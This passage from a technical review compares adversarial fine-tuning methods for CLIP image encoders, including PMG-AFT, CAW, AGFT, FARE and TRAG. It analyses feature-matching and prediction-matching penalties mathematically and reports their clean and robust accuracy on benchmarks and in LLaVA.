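| 1 | 2 | 54.19 | 31.52 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 53.37 | 31.28 |

The frozen-model term alone recovers 87% of the clean accuracy that TeCoA loses, but adds only 1.5 points of robust accuracy. Adding the consistency term at full weight (β = 1) raises robust accuracy by another 3.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.6, a loss of about 0.7 points for each point gained. The share of lost clean accuracy recovered falls to 67%. Doubling the weight lowers both clean and robust accuracy.

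Different penalties also serve different purposes in adversarial prompt tuning. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) keeps CLIP's weights fixed and trains small vectors that are added to the inputs of its layers. On Stanford Cars, its method, CAPT, had higher clean accuracy with a penalty tied to the frozen model's clean predictions (75.69% clean, 29.44% robust) and higher robust accuracy with a consistency penalty (73.88% clean, 33.24% robust). An adaptive mixture of the two improved on both figures (76.07% clean, 35.65% robust).

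PMG-AFT's robustness advantage over TeCoA is larger under AutoAttack, a stronger attack than PGD. At 1/255, mean robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 17.91% for PMG-AFT and 10.33% for TeCoA. PMG-AFT takes longer to train because it also passes every training image through the frozen encoder and the clean version through the encoder being trained. One pass through TinyImageNet took 849 seconds, compared with 551 for TeCoA.

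Results on single datasets are less reliable than these means. Many of the published percentages are multiples of 1/256 or 1/512, so Wang and colleagues evidently tested several datasets on only a few hundred images each. In a second set of measurements in their supplement, the original CLIP's accuracy is 45.31% on EuroSAT instead of 50.84%, and 59.18% on TinyImageNet instead of 56.03%, but its mean over all 16 datasets is practically the same.

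The supplement also shows that the clean accuracy recovered depends on the training setup. With CIFAR100 as the source dataset, TeCoA lost only four points of clean accuracy, and PMG-AFT recovered 0.7 of them, while robust accuracy rose from 21.35% to 26.06%. On TinyImageNet, PMG-AFT recovered 46% of the lost clean accuracy at a budget of 2/255 and 23% at 4/255. These two figures deserve some caution because TeCoA's clean accuracy hardly changed with the budget in these runs, although it falls steeply in other groups' experiments. At 4/255, neither method classified more than one in 200 attacked images correctly on Oxford Pets or Stanford Cars, probably because the training was too light for the encoder to adapt to attacks of that size.

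### Clean or attacked images for the frozen encoder

PMG-AFT uses the frozen encoder's prediction for the attacked image as its reference. At the start of training, the frozen and fine-tuned encoders are identical, so an attack that fools one also fools the other, and the reference prediction is wrong. The frozen-model term then conflicts with the label term.

An example with two classes shows how much the frozen encoder's input image can matter. Suppose the frozen encoder receives an attacked picture of a dog and assigns a probability of 5% to "dog" and 95% to "teapot". With equal weights, the label term and the frozen-model term balance when the encoder in training assigns about 40% to "dog", so it still misclassifies the picture. If the frozen encoder received the clean image instead and assigned 90% to "dog", the terms would balance at about 96%.

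The results for single datasets fit this account. When Wang and colleagues added the frozen-model term to TeCoA, robust accuracy fell on seven of the 16 datasets. On TinyImageNet, it fell from 19.33% to 6.64%, and the consistency term raised it only to 14.84%. The frozen-model term seems to preserve the original's behaviour around each image, including some of the behaviour that attacks exploit. This may also be why it protects clean accuracy so well. On EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset on which FARE recovered nothing, clean accuracy rose from 18.88% to 46.41%.

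The conflict should weaken as the two encoders become more different, because attacks designed for one network often fail on another. In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) attacked CLIP models at 1/255 and tested the resulting images on CLIP models with a different architecture. On several datasets, the accuracy of a ViT-B/32 without adversarial training fell by no more than 20%. In PMG-AFT, however, both encoders have the same architecture and starting weights, so attacks probably transfer between them more easily.

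Fu and colleagues used this partial immunity for training. They gave attacked images to a frozen ViT-B/16 and trained a ViT-B/32 to reproduce its predictions. With these targets alone, clean accuracy on the Food101 dataset fell from 75% to 61%. They therefore added a warm-up phase with a low learning rate, in which the ViT-B/32 learned to reproduce the ViT-B/16's predictions for clean images. They later mixed the weights from this phase back into the model.

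This seems to contradict the PMG-AFT ablation, in which matching predictions on attacked images preserved clean accuracy. The different reference models may explain the conflict. PMG-AFT compares the encoder with its own original, so the penalty starts at zero and only discourages change. A different network's predictions differ from the start, and training the encoder to match them on one source dataset is itself a large change. The learning rates also differ, so neither experiment settles whether clean or attacked images work better.

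Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, chose the clean image for the prediction penalty and the attacked image for an additional feature penalty. For their method, CAW, the loss is

L = −log pᵢ(z) + α · (1 − pᵢ(z)) · D( p(z) ‖ p₀(x) ) + β · ‖f(z) − f₀(z)‖

with α = 2 and β = 1. The factor 1 − pᵢ(z) is the confidence weight. It is 0.8 for an attacked image whose correct class has a probability of 20%, and 0.05 for one at 95%. Training thus concentrates on images that the attack can still change. As a result, the prediction penalty hardly protects the original's probabilities on images that the encoder already classifies with confidence. The feature penalty still applies to those images, but unlike in FARE its target is the frozen embedding of the attacked image, which the attack may also have moved.

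CAW's ablation used ViT-B/32, with TinyImageNet as the source dataset and a perturbation budget of 1/255. With the label term alone, mean accuracy over 15 datasets was 45.58% clean and 30.39% robust. Adding the weighted prediction penalty raised these to 51.50% and 33.64%, and adding the feature penalty as well raised them to 53.65% and 34.92%. The original CLIP has a clean accuracy of 64.42%, so the full method recovers 43% of the clean accuracy lost with the label term alone.

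CAW's prediction penalty adds less clean accuracy than PMG-AFT's frozen-model term (5.9 points versus 11.3) but more robust accuracy (3.3 versus 1.5). This would be expected if predictions on attacked images, unlike those on clean images, carry over some of the original model's weakness. But CAW also uses the confidence weight and twice the learning rate, and its robustness evaluation uses 100 PGD steps instead of ten. Neither paper tests the effect of changing only the image given to the frozen encoder.

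Naghavian and Tavassolipour report that CAW reaches 33.51% accuracy under AutoAttack and 53.75% on clean images, compared with 31.55% and 47.28% for PMG-AFT. They took the PMG-AFT figures from another group's rerun, in which its clean accuracy is much lower than in the original paper. CAW's advantage in robustness is also limited to small attacks. Under PGD, it leads PMG-AFT by 1.7 points at 1/255 but by only 0.3 points when averaged over perturbation sizes of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, so it must trail by about half a point, on average, at the two larger sizes.

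### The direction of the KL divergence

The KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. PMG-AFT and CAW both put the encoder being trained first and the reference second.

Suppose that, for a picture of a dog, the frozen encoder predicts "dog" with 60% probability, "wolf" with 39% and "teapot" with 1%. The table shows the penalty in each direction for two predictions the encoder being trained might make.

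| Prediction (dog, wolf, teapot) | Encoder in training first | Frozen encoder first |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.44 | 1.13 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.78 | 0.31 |

Which prediction is penalized more depends on the direction. When the encoder in training comes first, its own probabilities weight the logarithms, so a class to which it gives 30% and the frozen encoder gives 1% adds a large penalty, while a class whose probability has nearly vanished adds almost nothing. When the frozen encoder comes first, its probabilities are the weights, so reducing the wolf's probability to almost zero adds a large penalty and giving 30% to the teapot adds little.

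Naghavian and Tavassolipour prefer to put the encoder in training first in the KL divergence, because a successful attack typically gives a high probability to a class that had a very low probability under the original. They report that their experiments support this choice, but their ablation does not compare the two directions. The argument also depends on the reference prediction coming from the clean image. In PMG-AFT, the frozen encoder receives the attacked image, so the class to which it assigns a very low probability may be the correct one. The penalty is then heaviest when the encoder in training classifies the image correctly.

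The two directions of the divergence give almost the same value when the distributions are nearly equal, so the choice between them matters most for images on which the two encoders disagree strongly, which will often be attacked ones. Putting the fine-tuned encoder's distribution first does little to preserve the probabilities that the original encoder gives its second- and third-ranked classes, and the label term also pushes those probabilities down.

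### Training on probabilities instead of labels

In *AGFT* (alignment-guided fine-tuning), Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026) removed the labels from the loss. They argued that labels make every wrong class equally wrong, while CLIP's similarities also reflect that a dog resembles a wolf more than a teapot.

The gradient of the cross-entropy shows how labels erase this information. A class's score is the image's similarity to that class divided by the temperature. For a wrong class j, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score is the class's current probability pⱼ. This is always positive, so training always lowers the score, and it lowers the score of a plausible class faster than that of an absurd one. If "wolf" has a probability of 30% and "teapot" 1%, the gradient for "wolf" is thirty times as large. The loss approaches zero only when both probabilities do, and it doesn't reward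 keeping the image more similar to "wolf" than to "teapot".

AGFT replaces the label with a full set of target probabilities qⱼ, which the frozen encoder computes from the clean image. The derivative becomes pⱼ − qⱼ. Training now lowers the score of "wolf" only when its probability is above the target, and raises it when it is below. The loss is

L = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of −Σⱼ qⱼ · log pⱼ(z)

This sum equals D(q ‖ p(z)) plus a constant, so AGFT puts the frozen encoder's distribution first in the divergence, whereas PMG-AFT and CAW put it second. AGFT's PGD attack maximises the same loss, so a low loss under the strongest attack implies a low loss on the clean image, as with FARE. This doesn't follow for PMG-AFT and CAW, because their attacks maximise only the label term.

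The targets are a flattened version of the frozen encoder's probabilities:

qⱼ = exp( γ · cos(f₀(x), g(tⱼ)) / τ ) / Σₖ exp( γ · cos(f₀(x), g(tₖ)) / τ )

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, and smaller values bring the probabilities closer together without changing their order. Cui and colleagues argue that the frozen encoder's probabilities reflect both the relations between classes and the encoder's confidence, and that a robust encoder should keep only the relations. They point out that adversarial fine-tuning lowers confidence anyway. Average confidence on clean images was 63.51% for CLIP, 54.15% for TeCoA and 53.81% for PMG-AFT.

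In the main experiments, γ is 0.4 and 1/τ is 180, instead of CLIP's 100. The encoder being trained uses the same τ but no γ, so it matches the targets exactly when every difference between two similarities is 0.4 times the original's. For example, a lead of 0.02 shrinks to 0.008. This agrees closely with the published measurements on clean images, where the gap between an image's highest and average similarity was 0.075 for CLIP and 0.029 for AGFT, a ratio of 0.39. AGFT's average confidence fell to 23.72%, so anyone using the probabilities to judge the model's certainty would have to rescale them.

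Cui and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and tested it on 15 datasets, including ImageNet. They tuned PMG-AFT's learning rate for the comparison because its original value was chosen for a smaller source dataset. The table gives means in percent. PGD runs for 20 steps, and the last column uses the first two attacks of AutoAttack.

| Model | Clean | PGD at 1/255 | AutoAttack at 1/255 |
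|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 66.20 | 6.24 | not given |
| TeCoA | 56.93 | 38.51 | 37.01 |
| PMG-AFT | 59.23 | 41.66 | 40.09 |
| AGFT, CLIP's own temperature (γ = 1, 1/τ = 100) | 60.97 | 45.07 | not given |
| AGFT, adjusted temperature (γ = 0.4, 1/τ = 180) | 61.35 | 46.57 | 42.81 |

AGFT recovers 48% of the clean accuracy that TeCoA loses, and it is also more robust. Most of the improvement comes from replacing the labels. With CLIP's own temperature, AGFT is 4.0 points above TeCoA on clean images and 6.6 points above it under PGD. Adjusting the temperature adds 0.4 points on clean images and 1.5 under PGD. These added gains may be slightly overstated, because the published comparison of settings uses the same 15 datasets as the main results.

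PGD makes AGFT's advantage in robustness look larger than it is. AGFT leads PMG-AFT by 4.9 points under PGD but by only 2.7 under AutoAttack. AGFT's low confidence may be the reason. PGD lowers the probability of the correct class, and when the probabilities are nearly flat, it can do this by slightly raising those of many wrong classes without making any of them the top prediction. One of AutoAttack's losses avoids this problem by comparing the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class.

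The two temperature settings give some control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy. With 1/τ at 180, lowering γ from 1 to 0.4 raised clean accuracy from 58.96% to 61.35% and robust accuracy under PGD from 45.81% to 46.57%. At γ = 0.2, clean accuracy rose further, to 62.00%, but robust accuracy fell to 43.00%. The targets are then so flat that the loss hardly rewards a clear lead for the correct class. With γ at 0.4, raising 1/τ from 100 to 220 increased robust accuracy from 43.17% to 47.08% but lowered clean accuracy from 62.20% to 60.68%.

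AGFT's gains over TeCoA persist at larger perturbation budgets. At 2/255, clean accuracy was 56.86% for AGFT and 49.69% for TeCoA. At 4/255, AGFT had 49.47% clean accuracy and 21.25% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 38.20% and 13.22% for TeCoA. AGFT recovered 43% of the clean accuracy that TeCoA lost at 2/255 and 40% at 4/255, only slightly less than at the smaller budget. It adds little compute because it needs only one extra pass through the frozen encoder per image. An epoch on ImageNet took 26 minutes with AGFT, 23 with TeCoA and 34 with PMG-AFT.

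To check whether the relations between classes survive, Cui and colleagues compared each model's five most probable classes with those of the original CLIP. They divided the number of classes that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. For clean images, the average was 62.48% with AGFT and 48.01% with TeCoA, or roughly 3.8 and 3.2 shared classes out of five. For attacked images, the averages were 56.12% and 42.98%. The embeddings can still move a long way. In a later paper on drift, the same group found that AGFT's clean embeddings were further from the original's than TeCoA's were, although AGFT kept more of the original's correct predictions under attack.

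AGFT also inherits the original's mistakes. CLIP classifies 59.53% of ImageNet correctly, so a wrong class scores highest in roughly four in ten of AGFT's targets. AGFT's clean accuracy on ImageNet is therefore close to CLIP's, at 60.11%, while TeCoA reaches 63.50% by learning from the labels. Under PGD, AGFT is still more accurate than TeCoA on ImageNet, with 44.95% against 41.29%.

The protection is uneven across other datasets. AGFT recovers 58% of the lost accuracy on Stanford Cars and on Food101, but none on EuroSAT or on DTD, a collection of textures. Its targets come from ImageNet photographs and class names, which provide little information about either of those two datasets. PMG-AFT's large gain on EuroSAT did not reappear when Cui and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, so the gain may be due more to the source dataset or the training settings than to the loss function.

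Whether matching the original's predictions recovers clean accuracy also depends on the architecture. With ViT-B/16, a version of the encoder that divides images into smaller patches, AGFT raised mean clean accuracy from TeCoA's 60.12% to 63.03%. With RN50×4, a convolutional network, AGFT scored 51.23% and PMG-AFT 49.23%, both below TeCoA's 52.04%. AGFT was still the most robust of the three on that network, with 30.56% accuracy under AutoAttack against TeCoA's 28.88%.

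## Which is the better thing to preserve, features or predictions?

Three groups have compared feature matching and prediction matching as penalties in the same training procedure, and their results conflict. Wang and colleagues found prediction matching far better for both clean and robust accuracy. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, found that prediction matching helped robust accuracy and feature matching helped clean accuracy. Cui and colleagues found feature matching clearly better for clean accuracy and prediction matching slightly better for robust accuracy.

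Cui and colleagues also worked out which kinds of drift each penalty allows. Their analysis explains part of the disagreement, and they used it to design a third penalty, TRAG (Textual Response-Aware Guidance).

### The drift each penalty allows

Write r₀ for the frozen encoder's embedding of a clean image and r for the trained encoder's embedding of the attacked version, both scaled to length one. The drift Δr = r − r₀ then combines the changes to the encoder with the effect of the attack. Feature matching penalizes its squared length:

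‖Δr‖² = Δrᵀ I Δr

A penalty of the form Δrᵀ Q Δr gives each direction of the drift Δr a weight, and setting Q to the identity matrix I makes every weight 1. If the drift has components of 0.3 and 0.4 along two perpendicular directions, the penalty is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, whichever two directions they are.

For prediction matching, write sⱼ for the scaled embedding of text j and pⱼ for the probability that the frozen encoder gives to that text. With τ for the temperature, drift changes the score of text j by aⱼ = (sⱼ · Δr)/τ. Putting the new scores into the softmax and taking the KL divergence, with the frozen encoder first, gives

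D = log( Σⱼ pⱼ exp(aⱼ) ) − Σⱼ pⱼ aⱼ

If every score changes by the same amount, the two terms cancel and the penalty is exactly zero. For small changes, exp(a) is about 1 + a + a²/2 and log(1 + u) is about u − u²/2. The first-order terms cancel, which leaves half the variance of the aⱼ:

D ≈ ½ [ Σⱼ pⱼ aⱼ² − ( Σⱼ pⱼ aⱼ )² ]

A variance is also half the average squared difference over all pairs, so

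D ≈ (1/4τ²) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ [ (sᵢ − sⱼ) · Δr ]²

This is again a quadratic form in the drift, but its weights are very uneven. Only drift along the differences between listed texts adds to the penalty, and each pair of texts is weighted in proportion to the product of their original probabilities. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence gives the same formula to second order, so the formula also describes PMG-AFT's frozen-model term, except that PMG-AFT's reference probabilities come from the attacked image.

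With only two texts, the formula reduces to

D ≈ p(1 − p)/(2τ²) · [ (s₁ − s₂) · Δr ]²

where p is the frozen encoder's probability for the first text. Suppose "dog" and "wolf" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so that their embeddings are 0.63 apart, and 1/τ is 100, as in CLIP. The table shows the penalties for a drift of length 0.01.

| Direction of drift | Feature matching | Prediction matching, p = 0.9 | Prediction matching, p = 0.999 |
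|---|---|---|---|
| Along the line between the two texts | 0.0001 | 0.018 | 0.0002 |
| At right angles to that line | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |

Prediction matching doesn't penalize drift at right angles to the line, even if that drift ruins the image's similarity to a text outside the list. Along the line, the penalty for the same small drift falls about 90-fold when the original's confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.999, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.09 to 0.001. A longer list doesn't remove this second weakness. If the frozen encoder gives "sports car" a probability of 99.9% for an image, every pair of ImageNet classes has a weight of at most 0.001 in the penalty. The penalty then hardly limits small drift in any direction, including directions that separate one make of sports car from another.

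The low weight is reasonable for the two texts themselves, because a more confident prediction takes more drift to overturn. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a lead of 0.022 in cosine similarity, and a probability of 0.999 to a lead of 0.069. The quadratic formula also understates the penalty when drift is large. If drift erased the 0.069 lead, the formula would give a penalty of 0.024, but the exact KL divergence would be 0.69. Prediction matching therefore resists drift that is about to overturn a listed prediction, however confident the original was.

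In practice, drift is too large for the quadratic formula to estimate the penalty well late in training. In the fine-tuned ViT-B/32 encoders that Cui and colleagues measured, the average squared length of the drift was at least 0.16, which corresponds to a length of about 0.4. However, drift at right angles to all differences between the listed texts adds no penalty, whatever its length.

Cui and colleagues also compared the two penalties numerically for ViT-B/32 before any fine-tuning. They measured how evenly each penalty spreads its weight over the 512 dimensions, with 1 meaning equal weight everywhere. Feature matching scores 1 by construction, and prediction matching scored low. They then measured how well each penalty's weights match the directions in which the class texts of other datasets differ from one another. Both matched less well than TRAG. For feature matching, this only reflects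 that class texts differ mainly along a limited number of directions. It doesn't show that penalizing the remaining directions is harmful. That depends on whether the encoder needs to change along them to become robust.

### The conflicting ablations

The table gives mean clean accuracy, then mean robust accuracy, in percent. Xing and colleagues ran their comparison twice, once with their own method, AdvFLYP, which trains on images and captions from the web, and once with TeCoA's loss on ImageNet's labels. The rows use different datasets and attacks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

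| Training | No penalty | Prediction penalty | Feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMG-AFT, TinyImageNet labels, 1/255 | 46.99 / 26.96 | 55.71 / 31.95 | 38.32 / 22.90 |
| AdvFLYP, web captions, 1/255 | 54.27 / 34.94 | 53.86 / 37.40 | 57.50 / 35.01 |
| TeCoA with AdvFLYP's penalties, ImageNet labels, 1/255 | 51.35 / 32.17 | 54.25 / 33.89 | 52.31 / 32.94 |
| TRAG's training procedure, ImageNet labels, 2/255 | not given | 54.81 / 34.91 | 58.69 / 34.44 |

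The prediction penalty gives higher robust accuracy than the feature penalty in all four rows, though the margin ranges from half a point to nine points. On clean accuracy, however, each penalty does better in two rows.

In the PMG-AFT experiment, the feature penalty did worse than no penalty. It was an L2 distance, which also penalizes changes in an embedding's length unless the embeddings are first scaled to length one. Wang and colleagues also tested cosine distance, which ignores length, and obtained 52.98% clean and 24.53% robust accuracy. This raised clean accuracy by 14.7 points, closing most of the 17.4-point gap between features and predictions. Robust accuracy rose by only 1.6 points and remained below that of TeCoA without any penalty. Normalization can therefore explain most of the feature penalty's poor clean accuracy, but not its poor robust accuracy.

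The cosine version also differs from the L2 version in strength. Squared distances between unscaled CLIP embeddings can run into the hundreds, while guessing at random among TinyImageNet's 200 classes gives a cross-entropy of only 5.3. If the feature penalty kept the weight of 1 that PMG-AFT uses for predictions, it may have far outweighed the label term. The penalty may have been too weak when Wang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence between predictions with an L2 distance, because the squared distance between two lists of probabilities cannot exceed 2. That run reached 48.21% clean and 27.23% robust accuracy, hardly better than TeCoA. The KL and L2 runs both penalized differences between predictions, but their clean accuracy differed by 7.5 points.

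Xing and colleagues scaled their features to length one but did not tune the weights of their penalties. The strength of their feature penalty is also unclear. Their formula divides the norm of the whole batch's drift by the number of images, while their pseudocode appears to average the drift of the individual images. For a batch of 256 images that all drift equally far, the pseudocode's penalty is 16 times as strong as the formula's. Their formulas for the prediction penalty leave out the temperature, but their code probably includes it. Without it, the factor 1/τ² in the quadratic form would be 1 instead of 10,000, and the penalty would be too weak to produce the 2.5-point gain in robustness that they measured.

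Wang et al. and Xing et al. gave the frozen encoder the attacked image, while Cui et al. gave it the clean one. An attacked reference should hurt feature matching more than prediction matching, because the target embedding contains the full displacement that the attack caused, while the target probabilities contain only its effect on the listed texts. The robustness gaps fit this idea. Features trail predictions by seven to nine points in the PMG-AFT experiment, which uses the attacked image as the reference, and by 0.5 points in Cui et al.'s experiment, which uses the clean one.

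The gaps for Xing and colleagues, 2.4 and 1.0 points, lie in between. Each of their penalties compares the encoder's output on the attacked image with two things: the frozen encoder's output on the same image and the encoder's own output on the clean image. The second comparison works against the attack and may offset some of the damage from the first.

But the reference image cannot explain the conflicting results on clean accuracy. Preserving features gave higher clean accuracy than preserving predictions in both the AdvFLYP experiment, which used an attacked reference, and Cui and colleagues' experiment, which used a clean one. When Xing and colleagues kept the attacked reference but switched to ImageNet labels, preserving features gave lower clean accuracy than preserving predictions.

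The penalties had the same form in both of Xing and colleagues' experiments, so the reversal must come from the training data and the main loss. Xing and colleagues suggest that attacks on noisy web images distort the embeddings more than attacks based on class labels do, which makes a feature penalty more useful. As evidence, they measured the angle between the embeddings of clean and attacked versions of 256 ImageNet images. The angle was 34 degrees in the original CLIP, 6.8 degrees after AdvFLYP without penalties and 5.6 degrees with both penalties. These figures confirm that the penalties reduce the effect of attacks, but they don't test the explanation because they include no TeCoA model for comparison.

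The quadratic form offers another possible explanation for why the prediction penalty lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points with web captions but raised it by 2.9 with ImageNet's classes. AdvFLYP compares each image with the 256 captions in the batch, most of which are unrelated to one another. A frozen encoder can often pick one of them with near certainty, which makes the pair weights tiny. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many dog breeds, which the frozen encoder confuses more often, so the weights stay larger and the penalty limits more drift. Nobody has measured the weights during training, so this remains a guess.

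No group changed these settings one at a time. Cui and colleagues' comparison is the fairest of the four, since both penalties used clean references, the features had length one, and the coefficients were selected instead of all being left at 1. Feature matching had 3.9 points higher clean accuracy than prediction matching and 0.5 points lower robust accuracy. However, the comparison includes only one strength for each penalty. A stronger penalty tends to raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, as Cui and colleagues show for TRAG, so prediction matching with a larger coefficient might come closer to 58% clean accuracy but lose some robustness.

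Combining the two penalties brought no benefit in this procedure. Clean accuracy was 58.72% and robust accuracy 34.44%, about the same as with feature matching alone. The combination helped Xing and colleagues more when they used web captions, giving 55.84% clean accuracy and 37.74% robust accuracy, the highest robust accuracy in that experiment. With ImageNet labels, their combination was no better than the prediction penalty alone.

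### TRAG's penalty

Feature matching protects directions that may never matter for any text, while prediction matching protects only those that separate the listed texts. Cui and colleagues looked for a penalty that favours directions likely to separate texts outside that list. To find these directions, they started from the 1,000 ImageNet class names, which they call anchors, and calculated how the output of CLIP's text encoder responds to small changes in its input.

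The text encoder first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. Let e be the list of these vectors for one anchor with n tokens. If e changes by a small amount Δe, the text's scaled embedding changes by about

Δs ≈ J Δe

where J, the Jacobian, contains the rate at which each output number changes with each input number. Drift in the image embedding then changes the image's similarity to the altered text, relative to the anchor, by about Δs · Δr. Directions in which the text encoder responds strongly are therefore directions in which drift could do the most harm to similarities with nearby texts.

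TRAG treats Δe as random, with equal variance in every input direction and a total that doesn't grow with the number of tokens. The average of Δs Δsᵀ is then

K = J Jᵀ / n

The next step is to turn K into a penalty Δrᵀ Q Δr. Making Q larger in all directions would always reduce drift but would also stop the encoder from adapting, so Cui and colleagues fixed the sum of its weights. Among all drifts with a penalty of at most 1, the largest possible value of (Δs · Δr)² is Δsᵀ Q⁻¹ Δs. Averaged over the random changes, this worst case is the trace of K Q⁻¹. If K has the values k₁, k₂, … along its main directions and Q has the weights q₁, q₂, …, the quantity to minimize is

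k₁/q₁ + k₂/q₂ + …

with the sum of the q's fixed. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one direction to another must change nothing, so k/q² must be the same for all directions. Each weight is therefore proportional to the square root of k.

For example, take two directions with k₁ = 4 and k₂ = 1, and a total weight of 2. Equal weights of 1 give 4 + 1 = 5. Weights proportional to k (1.6 and 0.4) also give 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. Weights proportional to the square root of k (4/3 and 2/3) give a lower total, 3 + 1.5 = 4.5.

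This produces a matrix Wⱼ = √Kⱼ for each anchor j. For a training image x, TRAG averages these matrices according to how well the anchors fit the image:

Mₓ = d · Σⱼ πⱼ(x) Wⱼ / Σⱼ πⱼ(x) tr(Wⱼ)

Here πⱼ(x) is the probability that the frozen encoder gives to anchor j for the clean image, tr(Wⱼ) is the sum of the weights in Wⱼ, and d is the number of dimensions. The training loss is TeCoA's label loss plus λ · Δrᵀ Mₓ Δr, with λ = 15, and the attack during training maximizes the whole sum.

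The weights in Mₓ always add up to d, as they do in feature matching, but TRAG distributes them differently for each image. Unlike prediction matching, TRAG doesn't weaken when the frozen encoder is confident. If the encoder gives "sports car" a probability of 99.9%, almost all the weight goes to the directions in which texts close to "sports car" vary. Ideally, these include the differences between makes of sports car, but the method doesn't guarantee it. A random change to the token vectors usually doesn't correspond to any real text, and the linear approximation holds only near the anchor.

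The matrices for 1,000 anchors took 6.25 minutes to calculate and don't change during training. On ImageNet with ViT-B/32, an epoch took 49 minutes with TRAG and 24 with TeCoA. TRAG trained for five epochs and TeCoA for ten, so their total times were almost equal, at 4.11 and 4.08 hours. TRAG used about 50% more memory than TeCoA.

### Gains over feature matching

TRAG reached 59.60% clean and 35.09% robust accuracy with the same training procedure as the two simpler penalties. Two variants of TRAG show which parts of the method matter. The first averages all the anchors' matrices equally, so every image gets the same penalty. The second keeps the image-dependent weights but assigns the matrices to the wrong anchors. The table gives means over 16 datasets, with a perturbation size of 2/255 for both training and attacks.

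| Penalty | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 58.69 | 34.44 |
| TRAG, same matrix for every image | 58.92 | 34.66 |
| TRAG, matrices assigned to the wrong anchors | 58.83 | 34.76 |
| TRAG | 59.60 | 35.09 |

TRAG gains 0.9 points of clean accuracy and about 0.7 points of robust accuracy over feature matching. Most of the clean gain disappears if the penalty ignores the image or uses the wrong anchors, which is consistent with Cui and colleagues' reasoning. But the differences are small, and the table has only one figure for each version and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The means also include ImageNet, the source dataset, so they don't show how much of the gain is in zero-shot accuracy.

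Plain feature matching in this procedure already had higher clean and robust accuracy than any earlier method that Cui and colleagues tested at 2/255. TRAG's choice of directions therefore accounts for less than half of its lead over those methods. The rest comes from combining TeCoA's label loss with normalized feature matching to a clean reference, and training settings such as the optimizer and five PGD steps.

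The choice of anchors also mattered less than one might expect. TRAG still did better than the earlier methods on both measures with only the ten CIFAR10 class names as anchors. Clean accuracy rose steadily with larger anchor sets, up to the roughly 21,000 classes of the full ImageNet collection, but robust accuracy peaked with the usual 1,000 classes.

### Drift and retained predictions

Cui and colleagues then used 500 images from each of 15 zero-shot datasets to measure how far each fine-tuned encoder had moved from the original, frozen encoder and how much of the original's behaviour it had kept. The distances in the table are mean squared distances from the original's embedding of the clean image. The prediction change is the KL divergence between the two encoders' probabilities over the dataset's classes. Retention is the percentage of the original's correct predictions on clean images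 that the fine-tuned encoder still makes under attack.

| Method | Distance, clean | Distance, attacked | Prediction change, clean | Prediction change, attacked | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 0.444 | 0.476 | 0.866 | 1.503 | 34.50 |
| FARE | 0.161 | 0.194 | 0.433 | 1.187 | 39.70 |
| PMG-AFT | 0.354 | 0.381 | 0.662 | 1.183 | 42.58 |
| AGFT | 0.599 | 0.613 | 1.167 | 1.500 | 44.97 |
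| Feature matching | 0.179 | 0.209 | 0.508 | 1.127 | 44.56 |
| Prediction matching | 0.326 | 0.346 | 0.632 | 1.073 | 45.49 |
| TRAG | 0.242 | 0.271 | 0.453 | 0.995 | 46.26 |

The encoder whose embeddings stay closest to the original's doesn't necessarily keep the most correct predictions. On clean images, FARE's embeddings differed from the original's by an average angle of about 23 degrees, and AGFT's by about 45 degrees. Yet under attack, AGFT kept 45.0% of the original's correct predictions and FARE kept 39.7%. AGFT's distance is large because its training targets are flattened, and an encoder can only shrink the gaps between similarities by moving its embeddings. The flattened targets also inflate AGFT's measured prediction change, because KL divergence counts a loss of confidence as a change.

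Part of FARE's low retention comes from training without labels rather than from distance. The feature-matching version in the table adds its penalty to TeCoA's label loss. It is almost the same distance from the original encoder as FARE but retains 4.9 points more. Retention under attack measures robustness as well as preservation, and a label loss trains the encoder to score the correct class well above the others.

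The bottom three rows are a fairer test because they share the label loss and the training settings. TRAG's embeddings drifted further than those of feature matching, yet its predictions changed less on both clean and attacked images. This supports the claim that the direction of drift matters as well as the distance. The differences in retention are less convincing because TRAG leads feature matching by 1.7 points and prediction matching by 0.8, while each retention figure has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, given that the original CLIP classifies roughly 5,000 of these images correctly.

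On clean images, a small feature distance still goes with a small change in predictions. FARE has the smallest values of both in the table, slightly ahead of TRAG. Limiting drift in every direction is undiscriminating, but it seems to preserve the original model's behavior on clean images well, and its weakness appears mainly under attack.

### Effects in a chatbot

The two kinds of penalty differ most when another network uses the image encoder without a list of texts. Cui and colleagues trained ViT-L/14 encoders on ImageNet at 2/255 and put them into LLaVA-1.5-7B without retraining the language model. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions on COCO and Flickr30k, and percent accuracy for question answering on TextVQA and VQAv2. The last column gives the COCO score under the stronger of two attacks at 2/255.

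| Encoder | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 | COCO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 101.94 | 59.07 | 24.48 | 65.60 | 40.41 |
| PMG-AFT | 93.12 | 50.69 | 24.08 | 62.76 | 35.78 |
| AGFT | 102.91 | 62.84 | 26.12 | 63.90 | 38.43 |
| FARE | 115.67 | 72.88 | 32.40 | 67.86 | 70.05 |
| TRAG | 116.15 | 71.38 | 32.68 | 69.26 | 73.47 |

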